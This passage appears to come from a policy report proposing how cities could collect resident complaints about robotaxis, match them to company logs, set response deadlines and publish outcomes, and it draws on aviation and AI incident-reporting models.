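Companies need a deadline for saying whether one of their cars matches a report. California's existing deadlines of 24 hours for dangerous events and 72 hours for the rest would work. Within 30 days, the company should give a cause from a fixed list, state how many similar events it found, and say what it has changed. The list should include "remote assistant's mistake", because the NTSB's preliminary account describes one on East Oltorf Street, and "intended behaviour", which would have covered the honking in San Francisco.

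Finally, the city publishes each event with the car's behaviour, the month, the block and the outcome, including cases where the car did nothing wrong. It also publishes the date of any repair, so that residents can see whether reports of that behaviour stop afterwards.

### The cyclist's report

At 8:10 on Tuesday, a cyclist sees a robotaxi drive between two cones into a lane where a crew is digging. The car stops, waits about four minutes and reverses out. She photographs it and fills in the 311 form when she gets to work. The crew's foreman phones his own department.

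Under current rules, this event might not enter any formal database, because the car hit nothing and left without needing help, and no police officer was there to write a notice.

In the shared system, an analyst merges the two reports that morning. One event of this kind is enough for a review, so she sends the merged report to the company at once. The next day the company confirms it has found the car and gives the software version. Its engineers discover that the software mistook a wide gap between cones for the end of the closure. They search the whole fleet's records and find 14 similar events in four cities, only one of which anyone had reported. On day 24 the company updates its cars, and on day 28 it sends the city its answer.

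The city also learns that the cones on Folsom Street were further apart than its own rules allow. It publishes the case and reminds its contractors of the spacing rules. If another car enters a closed lane in June, the analyst will know that the repair was incomplete or that there is a second cause.

The weakest step is the company's search. The company could reply that no car matched, either to avoid trouble or because someone searched carelessly. In this case, the city could use the photograph to object. For reports without a photograph, the state could check a random sample against the logs each year and penalise any company that had missed obvious matches.

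### What the developer can do

The company's logs show what the sensors recorded, how the software classified each object, and what it planned to do next. An engineer can use them to tell whether the car failed to detect the cones or detected them but misinterpreted them, two faults that need different repairs.

An engineer can then run the recorded scene through a new version of the software to see whether it does better. But the other people in the recording still react to what the car did that day. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, a recorded cyclist behind the car will ride straight through it. To test the change properly, the engineer needs simulated road users that can respond to it.

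Searching the fleet's records matters most for early warning. Residents may report only a few per cent of events, but an engineer needs only one report to know what to look for and can then count the rest in the records. However, if the cars fail to detect a low chain across a driveway, a search for cars that drove close to chains will return nothing. Bystanders may remain the only source of information about such faults.

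Before updating every car, the company should test the fix on old recordings, on a closed course and in a small part of the fleet. It also has to check that the fix doesn't cause new problems. For example, a car that stops at every cone will stay out of trenches but block a lot of traffic.

Having this data doesn't guarantee a good repair. Koopman reports in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that between the Phoenix freeway incidents of April 2026 and those in the Bay Area in May, Waymo took measures such as avoiding construction zones that were on its map. This would not help with a zone missing from the map. Koopman also found no sign of immediate action after the first incident. If a single event had been enough to trigger a review, Waymo would have started work more than a week earlier, though it might have chosen the same quick fix.

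Robotaxi companies have said little about how they use complaints from outsiders. None appears to have published a case in which it traced a 311 report to a log, found similar events and fixed the software. According to SFist, Waymo told CNN that it is working on issues that cities and regulators have identified, but it gave no such example. The best-documented cases are small, such as the honking, which Waymo stopped after a neighbour's live stream made it famous. There is good reason to believe that companies could use complaints in this way, but little evidence of how often they do.

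### Models from aviation and AI

NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of close calls and mistakes, and NASA's analysts remove the names before sharing the reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

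Much of the pilot reporting model suits robotaxis badly. Pilots often report their own mistakes, so a promise of leniency gives them a reason to report. It offers nothing to residents who report a robotaxi, because they have done nothing wrong. Removing every identifying detail would also make it impossible to find the car in the company's logs. A city should therefore keep the resident's identity confidential but leave in the details that identify the car.

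The aviation model would work better for people inside the companies. Waymo told CNN that it has 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. An assistant who wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals might explain what confused her, but perhaps not if her employer and the police would read her account first. A neutral body could collect such accounts, as NASA does for aviation.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) is meant to let countries describe AI incidents of every kind in the same terms. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Because its fields have to fit every kind of AI, they are too broad to identify a fault in a car. The OECD's incident monitor has a similar problem. Its entry on the flood recall, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis in U.S* (2026), lists the industry as "Mobility and autonomous vehicles", the harm as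 physical injury, and the system's task as recognition and goal-driven organisation. An incident in which a robotaxi drove past a school bus could be classified the same way. Cities could fill in the OECD's fields automatically so that others can count robotaxi incidents alongside those involving chatbots, but the cities would still need their own list of behaviours.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) made three proposals for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. Cities have neglected the problem of getting reports to developers, but such a centre would be easy to copy. A shared system for cities could have sent the Austin police's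 2023 reports about Cruise and hand signals to every robotaxi company, with confidential data removed.

The time and place are especially important in a report about an autonomous car because nobody can recreate the conditions on a particular street on a particular morning. With a chatbot, a researcher can often show the developer the same bad answer by repeating the prompt.

### Objections

The companies can argue that complaints distract from the larger safety benefit. Waymo estimates that through June 2026 its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is roughly right, a regulator who shrinks the fleet because of blocked lanes could cause injuries, since people would make some of those trips in cars with human drivers. That is a good reason not to tie fleet size to the number of complaints, but it doesn't justify ignoring a report,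 because looking up an event takes no car off the road.

San Francisco argues that companies have too little reason to keep their cars from obstructing streets, because some of the harm falls on other people. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority proposes letting fleets grow in five stages as companies meet standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of first responders. It would use the companies' own data to measure how often these happen per mile, which is fairer than counting complaints, provided the companies hand over the data.

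Companies object that detailed records would expose trade secrets by revealing where they operate and how well their technology works. The objection is partly valid, because a rival could learn a lot from a complete list of stops, even though anyone on the pavement could have seen each one. But California's regulators have let confidentiality claims drag on. The robotaxi claims have been pending for more than three years. The Public Utilities Commission has also repeatedly ruled that ride-hail companies' data should be public, but by September 2025 it had released only one year of reports, according to SFCTA. The shared system needs less data from the company, which would confirm a match and name a cause, while the sensor data stayed with the company and the state's auditors. Regulators should also decide in advance that the time, block and duration of a reported event are public, to avoid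 a dispute over each one.

A complaint about cars parked outside a house at 2 a.m. reveals where someone lives and when she is awake. Cities should store names and contact details separately, send the company only what it needs to find the car, and publish the block rather than the address. Videos need more care because they may show children or other drivers' number plates. The city could pass them on for the investigation but leave them out of the public record.

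**False or hostile reports.** Matching should catch most invented incidents, because a company can show that none of its cars was there. Real events whose cause is misleading are harder. In 2023 activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a passer-by who arrived later would have seen only a stalled car. The company's list of causes should therefore include interference, which its camera footage would usually prove.

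**Cost.** San Francisco recorded about 90 incidents a month in the spring of 2023. If each took half an hour to sort and send, the work would take 45 hours a month, a little over a quarter of one person's job. Austin's two or three incidents a week in 2025 would take about an hour a week. Software and legal advice would add to the cost, and people may report more once they see that reporting works. Smaller cities could share an analyst. SB 1246 would return its penalties to local governments, which could help pay for an analyst but would also give cities a financial reason to overcount blocked fire engines.

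California could require companies to reply to reports, but a Texas city could only ask them to. The state department in Texas could perhaps do more, depending on how it uses its power to set standards. Companies might also challenge state requirements by arguing that the matter is for the federal government, an issue that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) takes up. Cities can adopt a common report form without new powers, which avoids much of this difficulty. A common form would also help companies such as Waymo, which operates in 15 cities and could answer one kind of report more easily than 15.

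If engineers fix only what people report, cars will behave better on streets where residents readily call 311. The risk is greatest for local problems, such as a bad pick-up point or a fleet that parks outside someone's house. Cities can reduce it by giving equal weight to reports from bus drivers, fire crews and cameras, which also cover areas where few people complain. The bias matters less for faults in the shared software. Once a report from a wealthy street leads to a search of the whole fleet, the company will also find the same fault on streets where nobody called, and the repair will reach every car.
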